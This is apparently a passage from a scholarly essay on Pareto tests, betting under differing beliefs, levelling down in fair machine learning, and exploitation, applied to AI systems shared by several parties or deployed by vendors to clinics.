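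According to Mongin, most writers resolve the contradiction by keeping the planner rational and dropping the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler instead restrict the principle, so that the planner follows a unanimous preference only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. They show that she should then average people's probabilities and, separately, their utilities. If she gives the two duelists' beliefs equal weight, she puts each man's chance of winning at 50 percent and his expected score at −15, so she stops the duel.

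### Requiring a belief that everyone could share

Averaging gives the planner a complete ranking of the options, but she has to decide how much weight each person gets. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a more modest change. They keep the Pareto test and add one requirement. Option f no-betting Pareto dominates option g if:

1. everyone involved prefers f to g, judging by their own beliefs;
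2. there is at least one set of probabilities under which everyone involved would still prefer f to g if they all held it.

A person is "involved" if switching from g to f would matter to them in at least one possible state of the world. In symbols, the second condition requires a single probability p₀(s) for each state s such that, for every person i who is involved:

Σ p₀(s) · uᵢ(f(s)) > Σ p₀(s) · uᵢ(g(s))

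Now suppose that Alice and Bob shared a probability p that the cake is red. Alice would prefer the bet to splitting only if 30p > 20, so p must be above two-thirds. Bob would prefer it only if 30(1 − p) > 20, so p must be below one-third. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so the bet fails the no-betting test even though it is a Pareto improvement.

A theorem in the same paper gives a quicker check. A change fails the second condition if, under some weighting of the people involved, it doesn't raise their weighted total in any state. With equal weights, the bet gives Alice and Bob a total of 30 whatever the color, while splitting gives them 40, so switching from splitting to the bet fails.

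The no-betting test still allows people to trade when their tastes differ. If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, they can swap fruit and both be right. Gilboa and colleagues think tastes differ from beliefs in this way, because beliefs can be mistaken. Mongin finds spurious unanimity even where nothing is uncertain. In another version of his example, everyone knows the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect and puts up with the second, and the other group does the opposite. The test would approve this bridge, because the two groups have the same beliefs.

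The test also allows trade between people whose beliefs differ, as long as the trade doesn't depend on the difference. Suppose an entrepreneur is 90 percent sure that her company will succeed. An investor thinks the chance is 30 percent but funds it in return for half the profit. If he expects to gain at 30 percent, he would also expect to gain at 90, so both would still agree to the deal if he shared her belief.

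A designer can check the second condition of the no-betting test without asking the principals for their real beliefs. The designer needs to know only how much each principal values each outcome, and can then use a standard computer method to search for a suitable shared belief. This is an advantage for a shared AI, because Alice could get a better deal from Critch and Russell's robot by lying about how sure she was. The principals could still lie about how much they value each outcome.

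The shared belief doesn't have to lie between the beliefs people hold. Gilboa and colleagues reason that if people disagree, some of them must be wrong, and then all of them might be. An example from Mongin shows how this can happen. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, look at it in private and put it back. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say there is only a 10 percent chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, since the other person would have to draw white too. If both people give this answer, an observer can tell that both drew white, so the total is certainly even, though both thought that unlikely.

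However, this freedom creates a loophole. Suppose Alice and Bob add a clause to their bet that gives each of them a whole cake if the original one is blue. Both are sure that it won't be blue, so the clause is worthless to them. But if they shared a belief that blue had a 50 percent chance and red and green 25 percent each, the bet would be worth 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 to each of them, while splitting would be worth only 20, so the bet now passes the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that anyone using the test must be careful about which states to include.

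*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) shows that a sequence of changes can also pass at every step even though the combined change would fail. In its example, one person is certain that state 1 will occur and another is certain of state 2. The table gives the value of three arrangements to each person.

| Arrangement | State 1 | State 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
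| Start | First 0, second 0 | First 0, second 0 |
| Middle | First 2, second −3 | First −1, second 2 |
| End | First 4, second −4 | First −4, second 4 |

Both would accept the first step if they shared a probability for state 1 between 33 and 40 percent, and the second step if they shared one between 60 and 67 percent. But no shared probability would make both prefer the end to the start, because one would need it to be above 50 percent and the other below. A regulator who reviewed an AI system one update at a time could therefore approve a bet without noticing. This cannot happen with Alice and Bob because, as Gayer and colleagues prove, steps that only redistribute a fixed amount can never add up to a pure bet.

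### What stricter tests would block

The no-betting test can also approve a deal in which one party exploits another. Suppose the patients in group 3 have a baseline of 50. A vendor privately expects option C to leave them at 48, but they have seen its advertisements and expect 60. The vendor makes money either way. Both sides want the deal, and both would still want it if the vendor also expected 60. The deal therefore passes, even though the vendor expects it to make the patients worse off.

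Gayer and colleagues propose a test for detecting this. Its unanimity version requires a change to be better for every person involved according to every person's beliefs. The vendor's sale fails because the patients lose two points by the vendor's own beliefs. The cake bet fails badly because, by Bob's beliefs, Alice can expect only 3 from it.

Any change that passes the unanimity version also passes the no-betting test, but some changes pass only the no-betting test. Gayer and colleagues describe an entrepreneur, Ada, who would have to work 16 hours a day for three years, and an investor, Babbage, who would put in $1 million for half the profit. If the company succeeds, it will be worth $10 million, so each will make $4.5 million. Ada puts the chance of success at 90 percent and Babbage at 30 percent.

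Suppose the work costs Ada the equivalent of $1.5 million and both judge the deal by its average return. Ada expects to gain 0.9 × 4.5 − 1.5 = $2.55 million. Babbage expects her to lose $150,000 and himself to gain $650,000. The deal passes the no-betting test because both would expect to gain if they both held Ada's beliefs, but it fails the unanimity version because Babbage expects Ada to lose.

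It seems harsh to stop Ada from taking a chance on her own company. The unanimity version is more appealing when one side designs the arrangement and knows much more about it than the other, as a company that deploys an AI system usually does.

The economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a third test, which adds up everyone's utility using chosen weights. A change passes only if the expected total rises under every reasonable belief, meaning the beliefs people actually hold and all mixtures of them. Here is how the tests compare, with equal weights for the third.

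| Test | Cake bet | Cake bet with blue clause | Ada's company | Vendor's sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Pareto, own beliefs | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No-betting | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Total welfare | Fails | Fails | Passes | Depends on the vendor's profit |

Ada's company passes the total-welfare test because, even on Babbage's beliefs, his gain is larger than her loss. The test is therefore poorly suited to enforcing a no-one-worse-off standard. It also requires comparing one person's utility with another's.

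Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong have another version that needs no weights. Under it, an arrangement is inefficient if, for every reasonable belief, there is some alternative that everyone would prefer if they shared that belief. The alternative can differ from belief to belief. If Alice and Bob both thought that red had a 90 percent chance, the bet would be worth 27 to her and 3 to him. The robot could instead ignore the color, give Alice the whole cake 80 percent of the time and split it otherwise, which would be worth 28 to her and 4 to him. If they both thought the chance was 50 percent, splitting would give each of them 20 instead of 15. Similar alternatives exist for the beliefs in between, so the bet is inefficient. This conclusion is stronger than that of the no-betting test, which is only that the bet does not improve on splitting.

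### The case for letting people bet

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, argue that a regulator who tries to block bets cannot do it consistently. They propose three conditions that sound modest:

- Approve any trade that everyone involved wants if they all have the same beliefs.
- If several unrelated trades of this kind are acceptable separately, approve them as a package.
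- If a package of two unrelated trades is acceptable, approve either one without the other.

They prove that the only policy that satisfies all three is laissez-faire, under which the regulator approves every trade that the people involved want.

The proof works by rearranging trades. Ann and Cai think there is a two-thirds chance that the oil price will be above $100 in a year, and Bill and Djal think the chance is one-third. Ann and Bill will each have $1 whatever happens. Cai will have $2 if the price is high but only 10 cents if it is low, and Djal will have the reverse, so both need insurance.

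Ann agrees to pay Cai a dollar if the price is low and to receive a dollar from him if it is high. Bill makes the opposite agreement with Djal. The two people in each pair have the same beliefs, so the regulator approves both trades, and therefore approves them as a package. But each person would end up with the same amount of money as under this package if Ann instead bet against Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. The regulator must therefore approve that package too. By the third condition, she must then approve the bet between Ann and Bill alone.

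Both the no-betting test and the unanimity version violate the second condition. They would reject the package because no shared belief could make both Ann and Bill want their part of it, even though neither trades with the other. Crès and Tvede admit that the condition is disputable. Suppose a pill will either save two sick people or kill them. One plans to take it and the other plans to refuse. A regulator who hears about only one of them has no grounds to object, but if she hears about both, she knows that one will die. Crès and Tvede still think it would be intrusive to restrict people merely because their separate plans rest on incompatible beliefs.

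That seems right for people who have nothing to do with each other. If a company runs the same assistant for two households that never interact, it should probably test each household separately. The regulator could likewise group the traders by who has a contract with whom, and so approve Ann's deal with Cai but not her bet with Bill. Crès and Tvede object that traders would then waste time looking for partners who could help them get around the rule. This is a problem in a financial market with thousands of traders, but less of one for two nations negotiating a single policy for a single AI.

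The more basic objection is that blocking bets is paternalistic. According to Crès and Tvede, the finance scholar Darrell Duffie finds no compelling philosophical reason to ban speculation between consenting people. He also sees no reason to treat beliefs differently from tastes, since both are part of what a person prefers, and he points out that we cannot tell the two apart by watching what people choose.

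The cake illustrates his last point. Suppose Alice thinks red and green are equally likely, but she values a whole cake at 54 if it is red and only 6 if it is green. She expects 0.5 × 54 = 27 from the bet, as before. If half a cake is worth two-thirds as much as a whole one, she still expects 20 from splitting. Bob could have the opposite tastes. They would make the same choices as the original Alice and Bob, but now they share a belief and the bet passes the no-betting test.

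Someone who sees only people's choices cannot know which description is correct, but the designer of a shared AI can ask them. Gayer and colleagues also point out that people argue about probabilities and change their minds when they see evidence, while nobody expects an argument to make someone prefer the taste of broccoli to that of carrots.

Mongin's argument supports refusing to treat an agreement as proof of a good policy, but not forbidding the agreement. Gilboa and colleagues find the case for restrictions most compelling for institutions that handle other people's money, such as two pension funds betting against each other with their members' savings. Governments that signed up to a shared AI would be in a similar position, because their citizens would bear most of the loss if the bet went wrong.

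### People who cannot name a probability

All of this assumes that each person can assign an exact probability to every event. Many people would say only that the chance of a red cake is between 30 and 70 percent. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2022) argues that the no-betting test may then be too narrow, and extends it to people who judge an option by its lowest expected utility across the probabilities they consider possible.

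Suppose one farmer earns 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and another earns 10 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. Every unit of income is worth the same to them. Both think the chance of a wet year is between 30 and 70 percent, so each has a worst-case expected income of 3. If they pool their income, each is sure of 5. But no single probability would make both prefer pooling, because the first farmer prefers it only if the chance of a wet year is below 50 percent, and the second only if it is above 50 percent. The original test therefore rejects this sensible arrangement, while a test based on a shared range of probabilities accepts it. Crès and Tvede's result also holds for people with ranges, so extending the test to ranges does not answer their objection.

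Spurious agreement is also possible when people share a range of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* gives an example in which two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world, the reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second. In the other state, the values are reversed. Both politicians think the chance of the first state is between 20 and 80 percent.

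If the chance is 80 percent, the first politician expects to gain 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so she will not say that the status quo is at least as good. The second politician will not say so either, because he would expect to gain 10 if the chance were 20 percent. They agree, but each relies on a different end of the same range of probabilities. The reform lowers their total by 40 in both states, so a planner who gave them equal weight would keep the status quo whatever the odds.

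The paper proves that a group that always respects this kind of shared doubt can take only one person's tastes into account, unless everyone whose tastes count holds the same single probability. It proposes respecting shared doubts only where tastes do not conflict. The group's own range of beliefs must then include some average of each combination of probabilities that its members consider possible. If one member thinks the chance is between 60 and 80 percent and another between 20 and 30, the group cannot adopt 80 percent as its only probability.

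### Changing the delegates' instructions instead

Another way to deal with conflicting beliefs is to look for changes that would benefit everyone whatever the probabilities are. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study people who let representatives, which could be humans or computer programs, act for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every party at least as well off as under the original instructions.

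In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. A country without an army couldn't defend itself against a country that had one, so by default both commissions will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they will fight a devastating war. Neither parliament can predict what the commissions will do.

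The parliaments can give both commissions new instructions to raise no army but to decide as if two conflicting demands would still be as bad as a war. The table shows the actual value of each result to the two countries.

| Commissions' decisions | Original instructions | New instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand the desert | −5 each | 1 each |
| Only one demands it | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 2 for that country, 0 for the other |
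| Neither demands it | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions face the same choice with the same scores as before, so they should make the same decisions. The only difference is that a clash no longer leads to war. Aliceland may put the chance of a clash at 5 percent and Bobbesia at 50 percent, but both gain from the new instructions. The arrangement would therefore pass both the no-betting test and the unanimity version. The cake bet could never be a safe improvement on splitting, because whoever guesses the color wrong gets nothing.

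This argument requires two assumptions about the representatives. They must play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options, and removing an option that is always worse than another must not affect what they do. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions very weak, but the parties must still share these beliefs about how the representatives will behave. The guarantee fails if a representative that would have backed down from a real war becomes bolder when the war is only pretend. Suppose Bobbesia's representative would have given up the desert under the original instructions but demands it under the new ones. If Aliceland's representative demands it in both cases, Aliceland gets 1 instead of 2.

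The countries also need to see each other's instructions, and neither should be able to change its own secretly. A country that sent an army against an unarmed neighbor would get 5 and leave the neighbor with −5. Each parliament therefore makes its order conditional: follow the new instructions if the other side has given the same ones, and otherwise send the army and demand the desert. Computer programs that can read each other's code could follow such an order fairly easily, but two governments would need a treaty and a way to verify it.

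The guarantee also assumes that the countries don't change their representatives. Once a clash is harmless, each country does better by demanding the desert whatever the other does, so each parliament has a reason to appoint a more aggressive commission than it would have chosen before. If Bobbesia does this and Aliceland would otherwise have won the desert, Aliceland again ends up with less.

Safe improvements can be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under their two assumptions, deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game. Finding one is much easier if the parties can invent new ways to settle a dispute, but then they may have several. Giving the desert to Aliceland after a clash would be worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia, and giving it to Bobbesia would reverse those values. Either result is better for both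 countries than a war, so the parliaments still have to bargain over which one to use.

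## Why passing the test is not enough

The no-one-worse-off test does not restrict how gains are divided. Suppose ten people hold 10 units each, and one of them operates an AI system that raises the total from 100 to 10,000. The operator gives each of the other nine 10.01 units and keeps 9,909.91. Everyone has more than before, so the system passes the test.

The system has created 9,900 new units. The nine share 0.09 of a unit, and the operator takes the rest, about 99.999 percent. An equal division would leave everyone with 1,000 units and would also pass the test.

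Also requiring Pareto optimality changes nothing here. If the total is fixed at 10,000, giving the nine more means giving the operator less, so the operator's division is already Pareto-optimal. Amartya Sen made the general point in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that an economy can be Pareto-optimal while some people live in luxury and others nearly starve, as long as nobody can help the starving without taking from the rich.

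One reply is that the example should count welfare instead of units. Suppose the ten people also bid against each other for a fixed amount of housing. Each of the nine used to hold 10 percent of the money and now holds 0.1 percent, while the operator has 110 times as much as the nine combined. If rents rise and the nine end up in worse homes, the system fails a test based on welfare. But this reply does not help if the welfare of each of the nine also rises by 0.01.

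### The levelling-down objection

A better reply is that refusing the system would return everyone to 10 units. The nine would each lose 0.01 units, the operator would lose far more, and the only gain would be in equality. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Anyone who values equality for its own sake has to accept that an outcome can be good in one respect even if it is better for no one.

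*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that common methods of making AI systems fairer level down in this way. Its main example is an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones.

Suppose 1,000 white patients and 1,000 Black patients will develop cancer, and the system catches 800 of the white patients and 600 of the Black patients. The developer lowers the threshold for classifying a Black patient as high risk. The system now catches 700 of the Black patients but raises more false alarms. Lowering the threshold further would cause more false alarms than the hospital can accept, so the only way left to close the gap is to reclassify white patients as low risk until the system catches only 700 of them too. This would miss 100 more cancers among white patients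 without finding any more among Black patients.

This can happen unintentionally because a typical method searches for the most accurate system that treats the groups equally. The method loses the least overall accuracy by reversing the predictions it is least sure about in both groups, which raises one group's figure and lowers the other's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In the results they present, the methods improved the figures for the disadvantaged group and worsened them for the advantaged one. Standard fairness reports give only the gap between the groups, so they don't show this loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite research on computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by catching fewer cases, on average, in every group.

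Governments have levelled down too. Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its public swimming pools when it had to desegregate them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1971. White residents lost their pools without Black residents gaining any. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such responses also stigmatize the people who complained, by showing that the favored group would rather lose a benefit than share it.

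The objection is convincing about the cancer system and the pools, but it helps the operator much less. Dividing the 10,000 units equally would not be levelling down, since the nine would each gain 990. The objection applies only if the choice is between the operator's offer and nothing, and the operator decides whether those are the only options.

Even then, a known policy of refusing bad offers can leave people better off. Suppose the nine announce that they will reject anything below 100 units each. An operator who believes them should agree, because keeping 9,100 is much better than 10. If the operator refuses, the nine lose 0.01 each. The threat is worth making if it has more than a 1 in 9,000 chance of working.

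But the nine need a veto to make a threat, and a system can pass the test without anyone consulting them. Bachmann and colleagues note that a few decision-makers currently settle most of the important design questions in AI. They propose that stakeholders should have a say starting with the decision whether to develop and deploy a system at all.

### Fairness at everyone's expense

In *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (1999) extend the objection beyond equality. They argue that any principle of fairness that gives weight to something other than people's well-being will sometimes favor a rule that makes everyone worse off. An example of such a principle is that only drivers who were at fault should pay for accidents.

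The argument uses drivers who are all equally likely to cause an accident or to be the victim of one, so they all have the same interests beforehand. Each driver's well-being is 100 if only drivers at fault pay, and 90 if drivers pay whether or not they were at fault. An official considers the first rule fairer and values that fairness at 5 points.

Now suppose the fairer rule becomes so expensive to administer that well-being under it falls to 88. Every driver would prefer the other rule, but the official still scores the fairer one higher, at 88 + 5 = 93 against 90. Giving fairness less weight does not avoid the problem. If it is worth only one point, the official will still choose the fairer rule when well-being under it is 89.5.

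One solution is to consider fairness only when no option is better for everyone. Kaplow and Shavell object that trivial differences would then matter far too much. Suppose one policy is better than another for everybody, but better for one person by only a penny. Fairness would be ignored, yet it would count in full if that person got two pennies less from the policy. This is awkward, but supporters of the no-one-worse-off test can't easily object to it, because a penny can also determine whether a deployment passes their test.

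Kaplow and Shavell also concede that reason alone does not prove it wrong to choose rules that hurt everyone. They think the conflict should trouble anyone who cares about fairness, partly because fairness is supposed to protect people.

Their argument does not apply to the main complaint against the operator. They exclude concerns about the distribution of income that depend only on people's well-being, because such concerns need not conflict with the Pareto principle. For example, we could score each outcome by adding the square roots of everyone's holdings, so that an extra unit counts for less when its owner already has a lot.

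| Outcome | Each of the nine | Operator | Sum of square roots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 10 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Operator's division | 10.01 | 9,909.91 | 128.0 |
| Equal division | 1,000 | 1,000 | 316.2 |

This scoring ranks the operator's division far below an equal one, but never below life without the AI. A critic can therefore object to how the operator shares the gains without endorsing levelling down, but the scoring requires someone to compare one person's units with another's.

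### Better options that nobody chose

The test also allows wasteful options to pass. In the clinic's table, option D passes against a baseline of no AI, although A and B are both Pareto improvements on D. A vendor that had B ready could sell the clinic D and truthfully report that nobody was worse off.

This is probably the easiest of the test's faults to repair. The clinic can also require Pareto optimality, which rules out D. If A and B cost much more or would take years to arrive, the clinic can include that in their scores, and D might then be a sensible choice. The repair depends on the clinic knowing its other options, which the vendor may prefer not to disclose.

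Adding a fairness rule can make this problem worse. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) studies rules that define fairness in terms of cause and effect, using college admissions as an example. One rule requires a college to admit applicants who would graduate if admitted at the same rate in every racial group, and to do the same for applicants who would not graduate.

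The college has a limited number of places. People who want more students to graduate and a more diverse class may disagree about how much each goal matters. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that a college that follows one of these fairness rules will almost always end up with a policy that all of these people would reject in favor of another that produces both more graduates and more diversity. ("Almost always" is a technical term here, meaning roughly that exceptions would practically never arise by chance.) One prominent definition of fairness would require the college to give every applicant the same probability of admission, whatever their qualifications.

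The people in this result judge the class as a whole. An applicant who gets in under the fairness rule but not under the alternative would be worse off after the switch, so the alternative may not be a Pareto improvement once applicants count as stakeholders. The result should still worry a college that adopts such a rule to help an underrepresented group, because the rule may leave the college with fewer students from that group.

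### Gains that start from an injustice

Suppose group 3 scores 50 because the clinic has for years broken its own rules by giving the group's members shorter appointments than everyone else. With normal appointments, the group would score 65. Option B raises the group's score to 60 and passes the test by ten points, but the group is still worse off than if the clinic had followed its rules.

A defender of the test can say that these are separate questions. Option B helps group 3 and the short appointments harm it, so the clinic should install B and lengthen the appointments. That seems right, as long as the clinic does both, but the better score could make lengthening the appointments seem less urgent.

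It also matters who caused the injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation reports an example from the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in which a builder charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder profits from an injustice without exploiting the victim. An outside vendor that sells option B at a normal price is in a similar position. The clinic cannot use this defense, because it caused the injustice and also offers option B.

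A no-one-worse-off test also protects people who benefit from an unjust baseline. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention American college sports, where prestigious men's teams have historically received much more money than comparable women's teams. Most colleges could not afford to fund every team at that level. A fairer budget therefore has to take money from the men's teams, which the test would forbid.

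Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some levelling down when dividing money between teams, but not in cancer screening. The difference is that money spent on one team is not available for another, whereas catching one patient's cancer does not prevent the system from catching someone else's.

### Deals that benefit the people they exploit

A hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if the seller had never come along, because the water saves her life. But most people would say that the seller exploited her, and philosophers usually define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. In a fair deal, she would have got the water and kept most of the $1,000.

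Alan Wertheimer, a philosopher who wrote extensively on exploitation, identified a puzzle about such cases that is now known as the nonworseness claim. In the encyclopedia's version, a deal between two parties, A and B, cannot be worse than no deal if four conditions hold:

- A has a right not to deal with B at all.
- Both of them benefit.
- Both of them consent.
- The deal does not harm anyone else.

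If this is true, it is hard to see how the seller can be more at fault than someone who stays at home and sells the hiker nothing. But the claim could mean either that the seller's behavior is less wrong than it looks or that staying at home is more wrong than it looks. According to the encyclopedia, most people who write about exploitation doubt the claim.

A deployment can pass the no-one-worse-off test without meeting Wertheimer's conditions. The test does not require anyone's consent, and the clinic presumably has no right to ignore the people in group 3, since they are its patients.

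A software developer fits the conditions better. Suppose a developer has never supported the second language that group 3 speaks. It now offers a rough version of its note-taker that raises the group's score from 50 to 51. In return, the patients let it train other products on their recordings, which earns it $1 million. It could spend another $20,000 to build a proper version that raises the score to 60. The patients accept the rough version because it is better than nothing. By the nonworseness claim, the developer acts no worse than a competitor that ignores the group.

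Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, offers a way to resist this conclusion. Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, sets out his argument with the example of Bob, who needs $1,000 for a procedure to save his eyesight. A factory owner could give him the money, but instead offers it in exchange for 100 days of work in a sweatshop, 16 hours a day without breaks. Bob would gladly accept. Each of these statements seems plausible:

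- It is wrong to exploit Bob.
- It is permissible for the owner to keep the money and leave Bob alone.
- If one option is wrong and another is permissible, the owner ought to choose the permissible one over the wrong one.
- It is false that the owner ought to leave Bob alone rather than exploit him.

They cannot all be true, because the first three imply that the owner should let Bob go blind rather than exploit him.

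Horton rejects the second statement. Bob's work is worth far more to the owner than $1,000, so the owner could offer him the same money for much easier work and still break even. Horton holds that it is wrong to let someone suffer a significant harm when sparing them would leave nobody worse off. It is therefore wrong to leave Bob alone or to offer him a deal less generous than one on which the owner breaks even.

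This is demanding for the developer. The developer could spend up to $1 million on group 3 and be no worse off than if it had ignored the group, and the proper version would cost only $20,000. If poor medical notes count as a significant harm, it is wrong both to offer the rough version and to ignore the group. A competitor that doesn't serve the group is also at fault if it could have made the same arrangement.

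Muñoz objects that an owner cannot always find a deal that breaks even. His example is Hong Kong, where many foreign domestic workers work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and have to leave if they cannot find a new employer within two weeks of quitting. The government probably has little idea which terms would leave it exactly as well off as closing the border, yet the arrangement still seems exploitative.

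Muñoz rejects the third statement instead. He compares Bob's case with another of Horton's examples, in which a building is about to collapse on two children. A passerby can hold open an escape route, but doing so will crush both of her arms. She may refuse because the sacrifice is so great. If she accepts the injury, she must not hold open a smaller gap that saves only one child when she could save both with no greater injury. Saving one child is therefore wrong and saving neither is permissible, even though saving one is better. She may save neither because she has a right to avoid the injury, but that right doesn't justify saving one child instead of two.

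On this view, the developer may be free to ignore group 3 if serving it would be a real burden. Once it has decided to serve the group, only the extra $20,000 cost could excuse the rough version, and that is a poor excuse because it is just two percent of what the developer earns from the recordings. Muñoz's solution seems more plausible than Horton's for this case, because it rules out the rough version without implying that companies are at fault for every market they stay out of.

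Another response is to ask who produced the gains. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, uses the example of a cake. If A bakes it alone, A can offer B as small a slice as A likes. But if A supplies the oven and ingredients and B does the baking, the cake belongs to both of them, even though A was free to choose a different baker. Kates thinks defenders of the nonworseness claim treat sweatshop wages as a gift from the owner, when the wages are the workers' share of something they helped to make.

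Group 3's recordings are part of what the developer sells, so by this reasoning the patients have a claim to some of the $1 million. The cake example does not show how much they should get, and it gives little support to claims by people who contribute nothing, such as speakers of a language the developer never records.

Other philosophers are more permissive. Benjamin Ferguson argues in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* that we have good reason to think people validly consent in many standard cases of exploitation. If valid consent makes a deal acceptable, those cases are not wrong. Whether the deal was acceptable would then depend largely on what the patients knew when they agreed, including whether the developer had told them that a proper version was possible.

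Even if the developer is acting wrongly, that does not mean a regulator should stop it. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) defends the view that a job can be wrongfully exploitative even when outsiders should not prevent it. Whether the regulator should ban the rough version depends largely on what the developer would do next. After a ban, the developer could earn $980,000 from the proper version or nothing by leaving, so group 3 would probably get the proper version. But if the recordings were worth only $10,000, the proper version would lose $10,000, so the developer would leave and group 3 would drop from 51 to 50.

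### Harmless steps that create dependence

Repeated deployments can hurt people by letting the baseline drift, but they can also shift bargaining power even when the baseline stays fixed. Suppose an AI system produces 100 units of value a year for the clinic and its vendor to divide. Without a deal, the clinic could produce 60 on its own and the vendor nothing. If they split the extra 40 units equally, the clinic gets 80 and the vendor gets 20.

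The vendor then offers a free upgrade worth 2 units a year, which converts all the clinic's records to the vendor's own format. The clinic now gets 82. But if it left the vendor, it would have to re-enter its records and produce only 20 on its own. When they negotiate a new contract, the deal adds 82 units to what the two could produce separately. Split equally, this gives the clinic 20 + 41 = 61 and the vendor 41.

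The upgrade made the clinic better off when it arrived. The new contract is far better for the clinic than leaving, and it even beats the 60 units the clinic had before it bought any AI, so a test against a fixed baseline would not detect a problem. The clinic has still lost 19 of the 20 units it used to gain from the system. A comparison with the previous year would show the loss, but a price change is not a new deployment, so it may not trigger a test.

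Defenders of the test can fairly say that the clinic's director applied it badly. If she had looked beyond the end of the contract, she would have compared the upgrade with keeping the old version and still getting 80 units a year, and the upgrade would have failed. But that comparison would have required her to predict how the next negotiation would go, while the vendor was telling her about the 2 free units.

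Prediction is less useful when the dependence results from many separate decisions. Suppose a rival vendor has 30 clinic customers and needs 10 to stay in business. Twenty can switch to the larger vendor, one at a time, without affecting anyone else. The 21st switch puts the rival out of business and leaves every clinic with a single supplier. If each clinic tests only its own switch, only the 21st fails the test, although it contributed no more to the result than the other 20.

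*Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) similarly criticizes philosophers for often defining exploitation one transaction at a time and ignoring the social structure around it. Some accounts do focus on power. The encyclopedia describes Nicholas Vrousalis's view that exploiting people means using power over them to enrich oneself, even if the terms are fair. Richard Arneson replies that someone who sells a sandwich to a hungry person also profits from a kind of power, but does nothing wrong unless the price is unfair.

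The clinic's dependence matters however that dispute is settled, because the price it pays at renewal depends on how well it could manage alone. The philosopher Allen Wood suggests that governments can respond to exploitation by removing the vulnerability behind it instead of banning the deal. For the clinic, that could mean a right to export its records in a format that other vendors can read. With that right, the clinic could still produce 60 units on its own, and it would get 81 under the new contract instead of 61.

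## Why almost no deployment passes the strict test

Suppose an AI system affects 10,000 people, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of losing something because of it. If the losses are independent, the chance that nobody loses is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005 percent. On average, ten people will lose something. The system will almost certainly fail a no-one-worse-off test based on how each person actually fares, even if everyone else gains a great deal.

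The table shows the chance that nobody loses for other numbers.

| People affected | 0.1% risk each | 0.01% risk each | 0.001% risk each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.005% |

For an even chance of passing with 10,000 people, the developer would have to reduce each person's risk of being made worse off to about 1 in 14,400. With 100 million people, the risk would have to be about 1 in 144 million.

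Real losses often come in clusters, which makes it more likely that nobody loses. If the 10,000 people live in 1,000 households of ten, and each household loses together or not at all, the chance that nobody loses rises to 37 percent. If all 10,000 people lose together or not at all, it rises to 99.9 percent. The expected number of losers is ten in every case. A developer could therefore do better on the test by replacing many small, scattered flaws with one flaw that might harm everybody, which most people would consider a worse risk.

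The same system could easily pass ex ante, when we judge it by each person's prospects. If each person has a 99.9 percent chance of gaining one point and a 0.1 percent chance of losing 100, everyone can expect to gain about 0.9 points. But this helps only when nobody knows who will lose, and some losers are easy to identify in advance.

### People who lose because others gain

In the clinic example, option B raises the scores of all three groups of patients, so it passes if only patients count. It fails once we add the human note-takers whom the clinic plans to dismiss. The rival vendor loses a sale, and the interpreters whom the clinic would otherwise have hired lose a job offer. These losses happen because the tool works well enough for the clinic to buy it, not because it malfunctions.

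Few people would let a vendor veto a better product, and Nozick's proviso excludes losses from business competition. But the note-takers also lost to a competitor, in their case software. Counting their loss but not the vendor's requires a further reason, perhaps that losing a job does more damage than losing a contract.

Economic policy has the same difficulty. Kanbur writes that almost every policy leaves someone worse off, and that restructuring of any kind hurts some poor people while it helps others. National figures can hide this, because poverty may rise in one region or ethnic group even when it falls in the country as a whole.

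The evidence about AI and jobs is less clear than the clinic example. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they were not describing a general loss of work.

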